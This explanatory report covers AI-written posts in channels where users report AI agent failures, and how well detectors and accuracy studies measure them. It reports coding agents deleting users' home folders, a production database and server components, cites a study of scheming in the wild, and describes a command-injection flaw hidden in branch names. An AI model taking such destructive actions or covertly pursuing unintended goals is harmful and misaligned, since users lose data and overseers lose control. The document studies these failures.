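# AI-written posts in the channels where users report AI agent failures

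## How reports of AI agent failures reach developers and researchers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands or editing files. Agents sometimes do damage, for example by deleting the wrong folder or wiping a database. Affected users often post about what happened on a project's public bug list, in a support forum or on social media, and developers and outside researchers learn about agent failures partly from these posts. Language models now write some of the posts and some of the comments on them, which makes it harder to learn from them which agents fail, how often and why.

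An incident here is an event in which a deployed agent caused harm or acted against what its user wanted or allowed. A report is the first post that describes a failure, and a reply is any later comment on it, whether from another user, the company or a bot. A post is AI-written if a language model produced most of its text, even if a person posted it. The looser term "AI-involved" covers reports where AI found the bug or helped the reporter, and reports where readers only suspect that AI wrote the text.

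### A deleted home folder, July 2026

On Friday 10 July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer posted on X that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had launched that month, had "just accidentally deleted almost all" of his Mac's files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Matt Shumer* page, the model was doing a cleanup task inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a high-autonomy setting. A few days later the software engineer Bruno Lemos posted that the same model had deleted his entire production database, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Another developer, Joey Kudish, described an agent that finished its task correctly and then began a cleanup. When eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* covered the three cases, nobody had confirmed a common flaw.

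On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, offered a cause for the deletions in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions mostly happened when users gave Codex full access to their machine with no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files an agent can touch) and no auto review (an automatic check that rejects high-risk commands). Mac and Linux machines store the location of the user's personal folder in a variable called HOME. The model tried to point that variable to a temporary folder, but made a mistake and deleted the personal folder instead.

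That explanation fits Shumer's Mac but fits Lemos's database less well, because a production database is usually on a server, not in someone's home folder. Sottiaux was describing only the most common pattern. He also wrote that such deletions happen "extremely rarely", but he gave no count of sessions, and that number can't be worked out from public posts.

OpenAI's first remedies, according to Slashdot, were updating the standing instructions Codex sends to the model, steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards in the surrounding software. The company later told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened automatic checks on deletion commands and added safety training, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*.

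### Feedback commands, issue trackers and forums

Shumer posted his complaint on X, one of several channels. The most direct channel is the product itself, where users can rate an answer or send a complaint. Codex has a /feedback command for this, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI rebuilt it (Tibo is Sottiaux's nickname). A user picks "bug", "good result", "bad result" or "other" and adds free text, and engineers can then trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems down to the hardware that ran it. After the rebuild, the team began triaging more than 100 issues a day.

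But the investigation that led to the rebuilt command started with public complaints that Codex had got worse, not with feedback from inside the product. OpenAI's own usage and headline metrics showed nothing wrong at the time. Engineers needed private records to see where to look, and they found several small faults rather than one large one. For example, when the model failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which risks losing the file if something interrupts the agent halfway.

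Outsiders cannot read those private records, but they can read an issue tracker, a project's public list of reported bugs and requests, usually on GitHub. For example, the user lasertiger filed an issue on the Codex tracker titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, and put the cost of the damage at over $10,000. The tracker's form has fields for facts that posts on X tend to leave out. Lasertiger listed Codex version 0.166.0, a Business subscription, the model GPT-6 Sol and a Linux machine.

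The project's maintainers read and act on such reports. Four terms describe their work and that of the researchers who come after them.

- Triage is the sorting of incoming reports by labelling them, merging duplicates, closing them or passing them on. When a user named Wolak reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had run a deletion command from the root of the disk, Anthropic gave the issue the labels "area:security" and "bug", according to Docker, a company that sells software for isolating programs.
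- A reproducer is a set of steps or a piece of code that makes a reported failure happen again. Docker describes a Claude Code issue from November 2025 in which the agent had created a folder literally named "~" and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, which the computer reads as an order to delete the home folder; anyone with a disposable machine can repeat that step in two commands.
- Validity means whether maintainers confirmed that a report describes a real defect. Sottiaux's statement settled it for the home-folder deletions, while an issue that nobody has answered may be true or false.
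- Deduplication is the merging of several reports of one event so that it counts once. Four news stories about Shumer's Mac are still one incident.

Maintainers and researchers merge reports for different purposes, which causes problems in the counts. A maintainer wants one entry per defect, so they would merge reports from two users who lost their home folders to the same HOME mistake. A researcher who counts harm wants one entry per event and should keep those reports separate. For both, the outcome is a poor guide to which reports to merge. In the cases of Wolak's deletion, the folder named "~" and Shumer's Mac, users lost files in three different ways.

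Forums are even less structured. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user replied to the report *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that Codex had deleted 700 GB from a laptop the day before. A researcher who counts threads would miss this second incident. In *System security failure*, a user on the forum of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported that the agent had run a command to delete the home folder. The first person to reply wrote that the team was already looking into it. The forum software closed the thread 22 days after the last reply, and the thread does not include what the team found. Reddit and X have no bug-report form, so whether a post names the model, version or settings depends on who wrote it.

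### From posts to datasets

Researchers often see these cases only after someone else has processed them for an incident database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems did harm. The AI Incident Database filed Shumer's loss as incident 1671, with four merged articles and a named human editor, and a neighbouring entry there lists the same news coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a single entry for the whole cluster, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The same few posts on X therefore count as two incidents or one, depending on which database a researcher uses.

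The OECD marks that entry's summary, and its explanation of why the case qualifies, as AI-generated. The entry is dated 12 July, four days before Sottiaux's statement, but it already gives the cause as "misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". It also lists the system's task as "content generation", although the agent was running commands on a Mac. News outlets also introduce errors when they retell reports. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions "most commonly" occurred under certain settings, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always".

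Some researchers collect users' posts directly, partly because databases built on news favour newsworthy cases and can lag by weeks. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations and command-line sessions from X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They were looking for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend, and for related behaviour. They only included posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, which excluded people who described in text alone how an agent had harmed them. They too separate reports, which may or may not be credible, from incidents, which had to score at least 5 out of 9 on their scale and remain after duplicates were removed.

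### Vulnerability programmes and reports required by law

Two other channels would rarely receive reports of an accidental deletion. One is the vulnerability programme, through which outside security researchers privately tell a company about flaws that an attacker could exploit, sometimes for payment. The security firm BeyondTrust used this route to report a flaw in Codex. An attacker could hide commands in the name of a GitHub branch (a named line of work on a project's code) and so compromise other users of the project (SiliconANGLE, 2026). BeyondTrust reported the flaw in December 2025 and OpenAI had fixed it by late January 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection*. SiliconANGLE's story appeared at the end of March, so a researcher who relied on press coverage would have learned of the flaw about two months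 after it was fixed.

Legal duties to report are newer. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day duty applies to all frontier developers under the text of the law, which CounselStack reproduces, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as a duty for large ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires only large frontier developers to report, with a deadline of 72 hours. In practice, these are companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Caitlin Andrews in an article for the privacy association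 IAPP.

Neither law is likely to produce a record of deleted home folders. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the California definition covers catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a wiped Mac normally involves neither. Members of the public can also file reports in California and, according to IRMI, in New York. California's office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. It keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

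### Six ways AI enters a channel

AI is involved in posts in these channels in at least six ways. In some, a person saw something go wrong, so "AI-written" does not necessarily mean that AI invented the complaint.

1. A model polishes a person's text. A user who has lost files might type rough notes in Portuguese and post a chatbot's English version of them.
2. A model diagnoses a failure that a person saw. In December 2025, after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac, Claude read the log and picked out the command responsible, in an answer that Willison (2025) quotes. The command named three project folders for deletion and then "~/", the whole home folder. A murkier case comes from Google's developer forum, where Saw_Moe pasted the offending agent's own account of how it had deleted a week of work. In that account a command "went rogue", which is no evidence of a cause unless a log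 bears it out.
3. A model finds the bug. The security company Aisle used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.
4. An agent files the report with no person involved. Axios describes people who set up OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to search projects for bugs and submit what it finds. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some projects now get hundreds at one time.
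5. A model replies to someone else's report. Replies matter because they often assign blame. In the forum thread *OpenAI is deleting Conversation in Codex after making huge mistakes* (2026), one participant put the lost data down to the user's vague prompt. If a bot posted a hundred such answers, a reader of the forum could come away thinking that careless users cause most deletions.
6. A model sorts reports for the vendor. HackerOne, which runs vulnerability programmes for other companies, has released AI tools for the people who oversee them, and some agent makers use AI for triage as well.

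A single thread about a real failure can contain several kinds of AI-written text. For example, a user who loses a folder might ask one model to diagnose the loss and another to edit the report, then get a reply from a bot within a minute.

### Why an AI-written report can be true

A report is true if the failure happened as described, whoever or whatever wrote it. Claude's answer about the wiped Mac was entirely machine-written, and anyone with the log could check it by looking at one line. A report of a real event can still explain it wrongly, and people make this mistake too. The user who posted *System security failure* suspected that Cursor's agents "may be trained on malicious code", but nothing in the post supports that guess, and the user admits to having clicked "accept" on the deletion command.

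Readers can infer less from how a report is written now that AI can write it. A long, orderly report with a proposed cause used to take effort, which suggested that somebody had looked closely at the failure. A model produces the same text in seconds, whether or not anyone has looked. Robinson observes that many people who submit reports now cannot answer maintainers' follow-up questions about the flaws they claim to have found.

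Researchers need different evidence to study the prevalence, accuracy and moderation of AI-written posts. To estimate prevalence, the share of posts that models write, they need a representative sample of a channel's posts and a way to recognise AI text, usually a detector, which is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. The estimate is less reliable when the detector has a high false-positive rate, the share of human-written posts that it wrongly flags. To assess accuracy, researchers need outcomes, such as whether maintainers confirmed the defect, for both AI-written and human-written reports from the same channel. To assess moderation, they need evidence of what happened to a channel after its owners banned or limited AI-written posts.

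The prevalence of AI-written reports, their validity, and the number that moderators delete are separate measures. Suppose a tracker receives 900 reports, 300 written by models and 600 by people, so the prevalence is one third. Maintainers reject 200 of the AI-written reports and 400 of the human-written ones as invalid. Most of the AI-written reports are then invalid, but the rate is two thirds in both groups, so authorship does not predict validity. If moderators delete 50 posts for being AI-written, that count doesn't show how common or how accurate AI-written posts are, because moderators can delete only what they notice, and some of the 50 may have come from people who write like a chatbot.

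## How much of technical discussion is written by AI: evidence from text detectors

Researchers have run AI-text detectors on answers from Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), Reddit threads, and articles that reached the top of Hacker News (a site where technology workers share and discuss links). On Stack Overflow and Reddit, the detectors mostly flagged a few per cent of texts or fewer. Detectors can wrongly flag human-written texts at a similar rate, so the accuracy of an estimate depends on how well the researchers know how often their detector is wrong.

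### How detectors work

Some detectors need no training of their own. Fast-DetectGPT, which both of the Reddit studies below used, relies on an ordinary language model, which gives every possible next word a probability. Chatbots tend to write words that such a model rates as likely, and people stray from them more. Fast-DetectGPT adds up the log-probabilities of the words in a text, subtracts the total it would expect if the model had chosen the words itself, and divides by the usual spread of that total:

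score = (actual total − expected total) / standard deviation

A higher score means more machine-like text, but scores are hard to interpret without calibration on texts of known origin. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) took the titles of 300 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had four language models each write a new post for every title. Human posts from that period averaged −0.11 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.37, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 2 wrongly flags about 2% of the human posts and catches about two thirds of GPT-4o's. It catches only about a quarter of the posts by GLM-5.2, a 2026 model. A lower cutoff would catch more of them but also wrongly flag more human posts.

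A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it does not flag, which equals one minus the false-positive rate.

Other detectors learn from examples. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SOGPTSpotter*, trained one for Stack Overflow on 6,000 questions with accepted, well-rated human answers from November 2019 to November 2021. For each question they had GPT-4 Turbo write two answers. One, the reference answer, was deliberately formal and long-winded. The other imitated what a user might paste into the site, sometimes with filler words such as "you know". A neural network converted each answer into a list of numbers, and training adjusted the network so that the two machine answers ended up close together and the human answer further off. The training penalty for each question was

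max(0, D(reference, ChatGPT) − D(reference, human) + 0.6)

where D is the distance between two lists (one minus their cosine similarity). The penalty drops to zero once the human answer is at least 0.6 further from the reference than the ChatGPT answer is. To check a new answer, the program gets a fresh reference answer to the same question and flags the new answer if the similarity exceeds 0.5.

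Ma and colleagues held back 600 questions for testing. Their precision and recall figures imply that SOGPTSpotter caught 580 of the 600 ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 8 of the 600 human ones, a false-positive rate of 1.3%. The commercial detector GPTZero wrongly flagged 87 of the same human answers (14.5%), and DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, wrongly flagged 133 (22%).

Tests of AI-text detectors use text that is easier to classify than posts on a real forum. Researchers can only be confident that a person wrote a text if it predates ChatGPT, so their human examples are old posts. Their AI examples are unedited model output from their own prompts, whereas forum users in 2026 prompt newer models in their own ways and edit the output.

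### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

If p is the true share of AI-written posts, a detector flags p × sensitivity of all posts correctly and (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) of them wrongly. Adding the two and solving for p gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect disease tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and it flags 50 of 1,000 posts. The true share of AI-written posts is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%. About 34 of the 1,000 posts are AI-written, and people wrote about 19 of the 50 flagged posts.

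If the false-positive rate is 4%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.86, or 1.2%. About 12 posts are then AI-written, and roughly 40 of the 50 flags are wrong. The estimate has fallen by two thirds, although the forum and the number of flags are the same. At a false-positive rate of 5% the estimate is zero, and above that the formula gives a negative share, which means the assumed error rate is wrong.

Distinguishing a false positive rate of 2% from one of 4% requires testing a detector on a lot of human-written text. If a detector wrongly flags 12 of 600 human posts, its measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.5%.

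Sensitivity matters less as long as it is high. If the detector catches only 27% of AI-written posts, roughly its rate for GLM-5.2 at a cutoff of 2, then the same 5% of posts flagged and 2% false positive rate imply that 12% of posts are AI-written. A count can therefore be much too low when a forum's users have moved to models whose text the detector often misses.

### Stack Overflow answers

Ma and colleagues ran the detector SOGPTSpotter on 50,000 randomly chosen Stack Overflow answers posted from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, to 30 April 2024. It flagged 146 of them, or 0.29%, as AI-written.

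This number is strangely low. At the false-positive rate from its own test, the detector should have flagged about 670 answers even if people had written all 50,000, and the correction gives an impossible true share of −1.1%. That rate is based on only eight mistakes in 600 answers, but even the lowest plausible rate, about 0.6%, would produce nearly 300 false flags. The detector must have behaved differently on ordinary answers than on the well-rated ones in the test. Nobody knows whether its sensitivity fell too, but there is reason to suspect it did. The training examples came from a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated April 2024, the last month of the sample, so most AI-written answers in the sample would have come from other models. When Ma and colleagues tested the detector on answers by Claude 3, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 97.6 to 91.2.

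They also checked the flags on 50 of the 146 answers by proposing edits on Stack Overflow that replaced the whole text with a note saying that the content was AI-generated. The site's reviewers accepted 47 of these edits, and the answers were removed. This suggests that most of the flags were right, but the reviewers were not judging blind, because they had seen the note. The check also didn't measure how many AI-written answers the detector missed.

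The 0.29% figure is the share of undeleted answers that one cautious detector flagged as AI-written. Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers, and the sample could not include those that moderators had already deleted. Ma and colleagues tested only answers, so their work does not compare answers with questions.

### Reddit posts and replies

In *Machines in the Crowd*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected opening posts and comments from 51 large Reddit communities, including r/techsupport and r/learnprogramming, for January 2022 to December 2024. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 2.1 million opening posts and 9.0 million comments. They counted a text as AI-written only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT put the probability at 99% or more. They describe such text as marginal on Reddit overall, with peaks in particular communities.

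| Type of community | Replies: highest monthly share | Opening posts: highest quarterly share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 6.3% (r/askscience, July 2023) | 6.0% (r/CryptoCurrency, third quarter of 2023) |
| Social support | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) | 4.2% (r/tifu, second quarter of 2024) |
| Discussion | 1.3% (r/politics, September 2023) | 3.5% (r/changemyview, third quarter of 2024) |
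| Identity | 8.5% (r/teenagers, February 2023) | 7.5% (r/socialism, fourth quarter of 2022) |
| Chit-chat | 3.1% (r/funny, May 2023) | 3.3% (r/CasualConversation, third quarter of 2024) |

Monthly peaks tend to be higher than quarterly ones, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, discussion communities had more AI-written text in opening posts than in replies. Technical and other information-seeking communities accounted for 18% of the long comments that La Cava and colleagues examined, but 30% of those they classed as AI-written.

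The highest peak in each column looks doubtful. Fast-DetectGPT flagged comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed, and when La Cava and colleagues read some of them, they found unpunctuated, repetitive text. They suspect early text generators wrote it. But repetitive text is predictable even when a person writes it, so teenagers may have written the comments themselves. The peak in r/socialism falls in a quarter that was two thirds over when ChatGPT came out.

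The totals also depend on the cutoff. When La Cava and colleagues lowered it from 99% to 95%, the estimated prevalence doubled. They consider their figures conservative, and actual use may well be higher. But nobody can correct the figures for false positives without knowing the false-positive rate for Reddit text.

About 2% of active users wrote all the comments that La Cava and colleagues classed as AI-written. Readers seem to like these comments well enough. Votes for flagged and other comments differed clearly in 26 of the 102 community-months compared, and the flagged comments did better in 25 of those. Three of the cases were in r/technology. Since popular replies are more visible, AI-written ones may make up a larger share of what people read than of what is posted. Where votes for opening posts differed clearly, flagged posts more often did worse than human ones.

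Ibrahim and Zaki avoided the cutoff problem by not labelling individual texts. They measured how the average Fast-DetectGPT score changed between 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and 2024–25, separately for communities that give practical information (such as r/techsupport, r/AskProgramming and r/learnpython) and hobby communities (such as r/knitting). If the detector consistently scores certain writers as slightly too AI-like, that bias is present in both periods and cancels out.

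The average score of 274,411 opening posts fell by 0.102 in informational communities and by 0.155 in hobby communities, so informational posts became 0.053 more machine-like relative to hobby posts. Ibrahim and Zaki converted this difference into a share of posts by dividing it by the gap between human and machine scores in their calibration. The gap is 2.48 for GPT-4o, which gives 2.1 percentage points, and 1.56 for GLM-5.2, which gives 3.4. The 95% intervals are wide, with the GPT-4o interval running from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

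Ibrahim and Zaki's estimate of 2–3 points is how much more the AI-written share of posts rose in informational communities than in hobby communities, not the total share that is AI-written. They would have got the same estimate if the share had risen by 10 points in hobby communities and by 12 or 13 in informational ones. The estimated extra rise was larger in emotional-support communities (3.0–4.8 points) and in curiosity communities such as r/explainlikeimfive (5.0–7.9 points).

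Ibrahim and Zaki found no extra rise in replies. Using Fast-DetectGPT, they estimated a relative fall of 5.7 points across 223,775 comments. They did not trust that detector on comments, so they added Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models. With Binoculars, they estimated a change of −0.5 or −0.8 points, with intervals that include zero.

The calibration for replies is too weak to conclude that people on Reddit still get their answers from people, though the results point that way.

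Fast-DetectGPT does no better than random flagging on GLM-5.2's comments, since a cutoff that wrongly flags 2% of human comments would catch only about 2% of GLM-5.2's. Binoculars does well on replies by GPT-4o and fairly well on those by Claude Sonnet 4, but Ibrahim and Zaki judged it unusable for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Their finding covers only replies from models whose text Binoculars can detect. The same weakness probably affects the comment figures of La Cava and colleagues, although their longer texts should make detection easier.

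### Hacker News

In *How much of HN is AI?*, the security researcher Michal Zalewski, who blogs as lcamtuf, ran the top five Hacker News stories for each day of February 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. One of the stories it flagged compared AI to an exoskeleton rather than a co-worker. He argues that detectors can work even though AI prose is human-like, because a model writing the same essay twice will use much the same style, and few people share that exact mix of habits.

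A commenter in a Hacker News thread quotes a later count in which 40% of the February line-up was either about AI or written by AI. The AI-written share was therefore at most about 40%, and probably well below that, since many stories about AI have human authors. In the later month, the combined figure was 50–60%. People often confuse stories about AI with stories written by AI. *How much of Hacker News is AI?* (beekthos, 2026) reports that 14.4% of new titles in 2026 contain the word "AI", which measures only what the submitted stories are about.

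Zalewski read every story that Pangram flagged and agreed with the results, but said it had missed a couple. Like the Stack Overflow reviewers, he knew the detector's result before he judged. People are also poor at recognising AI-written text. In a 2025 study they did no better than chance, and in another they recognised 57% of AI-written and 64% of human-written German theses, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026). Practice may help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that people who often write with ChatGPT are accurate judges.

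Zalewski tested only the linked articles, although the comments beneath them are closer to the replies in a support forum. The programmer Armin Ronacher writes that some Hacker News comments now read to him like model output, including comments by people he knows to be real. He worries that his own writing is drifting the same way because he reads so much AI text. If he is right, detectors calibrated on human writing from before 2022 will wrongly flag more and more people.

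### Code, and text that is short, edited or translated

The worst results come from software projects. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied eight detectors to code comments, the notes programmers leave inside source files, and a ninth to the code itself. The comments and code came from yearly snapshots of eight well-known projects from 2021 to 2025.

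The detectors' cutoffs were set using comments from files last modified before 2021 and comments written by models. Even with cutoffs chosen on this material, the detectors wrongly flagged between 16% and 56% of the 225 human-written comments. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged the fewest, at 16%, and caught 69% of the machine-written comments. Binoculars caught 79% but wrongly flagged 32%. DetectGPT caught 65% and wrongly flagged 56%, which is little better than chance.

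The detector for code flagged 82% of Google's Go-github project in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and 70% in 2025. Ji and colleagues warn against reading the early figures as AI use and point to repetitive, template-like code as one cause. In the Zap project, several detectors flagged nearly every comment. Most of the flagged comments that Ji and colleagues sorted by hand were notices about authorship, licensing and the like. Such notices follow set wording, so they are predictable even when a person added them.

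Ma and colleagues found that the detector SOGPTSpotter could mistake a human answer for a machine's when the answer had a long piece of code and little prose. Bug reports pose the same problem, because much of a good report consists of error messages, commands and logs.

Short texts give a detector too few words to average over. Every detector that Ma and colleagues tested performed better on longer texts, and two of their three rejected edits concerned answers of under 30 tokens. One of those answers advised the user to clear the caches in Android Studio, which a person and a chatbot would word in much the same way. Researchers usually deal with this by dropping short texts. La Cava and colleagues set a 250-token minimum, which removed about half of the opening posts and three quarters of the comments, so their figures for replies describe only about the longest quarter. None of these methods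 can classify a reply as short as "same here since the last update".

When a person and a model have both worked on a text, it is unclear whether a detector should label it AI-written. On writethatblog, a contributor describes writers who draft an article from scratch, sometimes in a second language, and then ask a model to polish it or correct the English. Whether the model produced most of the final text depends on how much it rewrote, but a detector returns one score for the whole text. Editing AI text can also make it harder to detect. When Ma and colleagues replaced words in ChatGPT answers with synonyms, SOGPTSpotter's F1 score fell from 97.6 to 94.4, and paraphrasing lowered GPTZero's from 79.2 to 73.1. They did not test answers that a person had partly rewritten, which they acknowledge is a realistic case.

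Reports translated by a chatbot are harder still to classify, because the user supplies all the facts but the model chooses every word. A detector works from word choice, so it will tend to flag a translated report, which is correct by the definition used here. Ibrahim and Zaki cite earlier research showing that detectors are also biased against people who write in English as a second language without any AI. An international support forum could therefore have a higher false-positive rate than the forum on which a team calibrated its detector.

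### Why estimates differ between platforms

Some of the variation comes from the methods. The Stack Overflow figure is a share of surviving answers, La Cava and colleagues report peaks among long texts, and Ibrahim and Zaki report a difference between two groups of communities. The periods and the models people were using also differ.

Some of the difference between sites is probably real. La Cava and colleagues cite a study by Sun and co-authors, who estimated that about 2.5% of Reddit posts were AI-written between January 2022 and July 2024, compared with about 40% of contributions on the publishing site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora. Detectors may make more mistakes on polished writing than on casual posts, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. People who write to attract readers or income also have more reason to produce text in bulk than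 someone asking for help with a broken laptop. The web as a whole also looks different from forums. The Pew Research Center found that a third of web pages are now written with AI, according to Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026). The Hallucination HQ's *The web is talking to itself* (2026), apparently about the same research, limits the claim to pages published since ChatGPT's launch. "Written with AI" may also include pages that a model only helped with.

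None of these studies measured a forum about an AI product. The closest communities in the Reddit samples are general ones such as r/techsupport and r/learnprogramming. The share of AI-written posts could easily be higher on a forum for users of Codex, Claude Code or Cursor, because everyone there has a model at hand and can ask it to write the post, often the same model that caused the failure. These forums are also small enough for a few prolific accounts to change the share from one month to the next.

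## How accurate AI-written technical answers are: evidence from comparisons

Researchers have mostly studied the accuracy of AI-written technical answers by giving a model questions from Stack Overflow and comparing its answers with human ones. These are programming questions, not complaints about agents, so the results apply only partly to failure reports.

### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow in 2023

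The best-known figure, from *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), is that 52% of ChatGPT's programming answers contain errors. The study used 517 Stack Overflow questions, about a third each on concepts, how-to and debugging. Roughly half were older than ChatGPT, and they ranged from some of the site's most viewed to some of its least viewed. The researchers pasted each question into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and kept the first answer.

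Two members of Kabir's team labelled the AI-written answers sentence by sentence, checking them against documentation, tutorials and the accepted answer (the one the asker had marked as solving the problem). They looked for false facts, misunderstandings of the question, faulty code and misused terms, and counted an answer as correct only if it had none of these. The 52% of answers judged incorrect therefore includes answers with one wrong term as well as answers that would break the user's program. The team didn't search the human answers for errors in the same way, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 52%.

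Misunderstanding was the most common problem, affecting 54% of the faulty answers. In many debugging cases, ChatGPT's fix was for the wrong part of the code. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer would catch immediately. Most of the rest were logic errors or calls to functions that didn't exist or didn't work as described.

ChatGPT did worse on questions that were less likely to have been in its training data. The error rate was 47% for questions posted before ChatGPT's release and 58% for later ones, and it rose from 45% for the most viewed questions to 58% for the least viewed. A question about last week's version of a coding agent is both new and little viewed. The error rate for debugging questions was 55%, only slightly higher than the 52–53% for other types.

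Kabir and colleagues then gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of answers, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT. The participants could run code and search the web, but they failed to spot the incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of them attributed such misses to ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the pairs, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions incorrectly, so about 63% would have been wrong even if the participants had picked among its answers at random.

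The participants also recognised the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time, much better than the people in the recognition studies described above. But they had a human answer next to it, which readers of a forum thread often don't have.

GPT-4 was already out when the study appeared. Kabir and colleagues tested it on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered 6 correctly. If it had done equally well on all the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, its overall error rate would have been about 37%, plus any errors on questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

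### Later comparisons measure different things

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, set out to measure the "reliability" of AI answers. Their paper appeared in July 2025, but the models were from 2023 or earlier: GPT-3.5 and Meta's small Llama-2-7b. They gave both models 768 questions, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after, and scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the accepted one, a measure the detector SOGPTSpotter also uses. Out of a maximum of 1, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.64 and Llama-2 averaged 0.62.

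These scores measure how closely an answer resembles the accepted one, not whether it is correct. One user wanted the names of all the empty entries in a Java table. Llama-2's code returned the empty values instead of the names, but it scored 0.89 because it looked like the accepted answer. Another user asked how to export a fillable PDF from Power BI. ChatGPT correctly replied that this was impossible and suggested alternatives, but it scored 0.10.

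Da Silva and colleagues also had the two models rate how similar the answers were in meaning. Llama-2 rated 7% of the answers as low in similarity and ChatGPT 22%, while a human check of a sample put the figure at about 44%. ChatGPT often gave a different rating when asked again. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rely on these ratings. Newer models probably rate similarity better, but any accuracy figure based on a model's grading needs a human check of this kind.

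*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) compares posts from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch, with the same months a year earlier as a control. Its main measurements concern questions, which became longer and harder after the launch. The changes are modest. For example, the difficulty of Java questions rose by 11% of a standard deviation. People may now take easy questions to a chatbot and post the rest, which would be consistent with these results. If so, a model's accuracy on old questions will overstate its accuracy on the questions people still post. The same selection probably affects failure reports, since someone whose coding agent has misbehaved can ask the agent about it before going to a forum.

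Three studies from 2026 used newer models. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, on 482 Stack Overflow questions about particular Java projects. The models scored about 58% without help and about 64% when a search system fetched relevant parts of the project's code. Some of the high scores came from answers that repeated Stack Overflow posts word for word. Scores were lower on questions posted after the models' training data ended, much as Kabir and colleagues had found for GPT-3.5.

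The second study, *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026), used detailed marking schemes to grade 20 models on questions drawn from GitHub discussions of proposed code changes. The best three (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, all from 2025) scored between 68% and 69%, mostly from partial credit. The best models answered at most two questions completely correctly in every trial, and on average 58% of responses contained a false statement.

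Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, tested the most recent models of the three studies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. Nineteen engineers compared the models' answers with the accepted ones on 363 questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips. The models' answers fully covered the accepted answer in 51% of cases, partly covered it in 41% and missed it in 8%. Hu and colleagues warn against reading the remaining 49% as an error rate, because a question can have several good answers. The engineers also knew which answers came from a model, which may have influenced their ratings.

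The accepted answer is an imperfect measure of quality. In an experiment reported in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), people who saw only the text of the answers agreed with the choice of best answer on Stack Overflow 66% of the time.

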